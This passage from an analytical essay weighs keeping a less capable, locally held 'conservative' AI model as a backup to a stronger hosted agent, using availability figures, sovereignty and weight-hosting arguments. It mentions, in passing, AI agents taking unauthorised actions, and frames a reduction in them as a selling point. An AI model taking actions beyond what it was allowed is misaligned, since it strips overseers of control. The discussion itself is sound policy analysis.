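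Availability alone is a weaker reason to choose a less capable model. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first in a test of real-world work, with 1,818 points to 1,638 for Claude Opus 4.8, and noted that Fable 5 was "not currently available for use". Suppose an office has 100 tasks a day, and a strong hosted model completes 90 of them while a less capable model on the office's own computers completes 70. If the hosted model is unavailable for 19 days a year, roughly the length of the June cut-off, it completes 31,140 tasks that year, against 25,550 for the local model.

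The conservative model looks better as a backup. During those 19 days it would complete 1,330 tasks that would otherwise have to wait, some of them possibly urgent. An office could keep it for emergencies and to check its main agent's advice. A developer might find it easier to sell the office a second model than to persuade it to give up its agent.

Control and low agency are separate features. Nvidia already sells agents that a government can hold and freeze, and Reflection intends to compete at the frontier. If a buyer can get control from a stronger agent, a conservative tier has to offer another benefit, such as much less testing or a measured reduction in unauthorised actions. An American developer would also struggle to sell France a model on the grounds of sovereignty unless it let France hold the weights.

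Publishing the weights could undo the safety benefit, because anyone could use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent. A developer could instead install the weights on a government's network, as OpenAI did with o3 at Los Alamos. The government could still retrain its copy, but an office that had chosen the model for its caution would have little reason to. The developer would also gain a customer who could test the same version for years and find out whether it takes fewer unauthorised actions.
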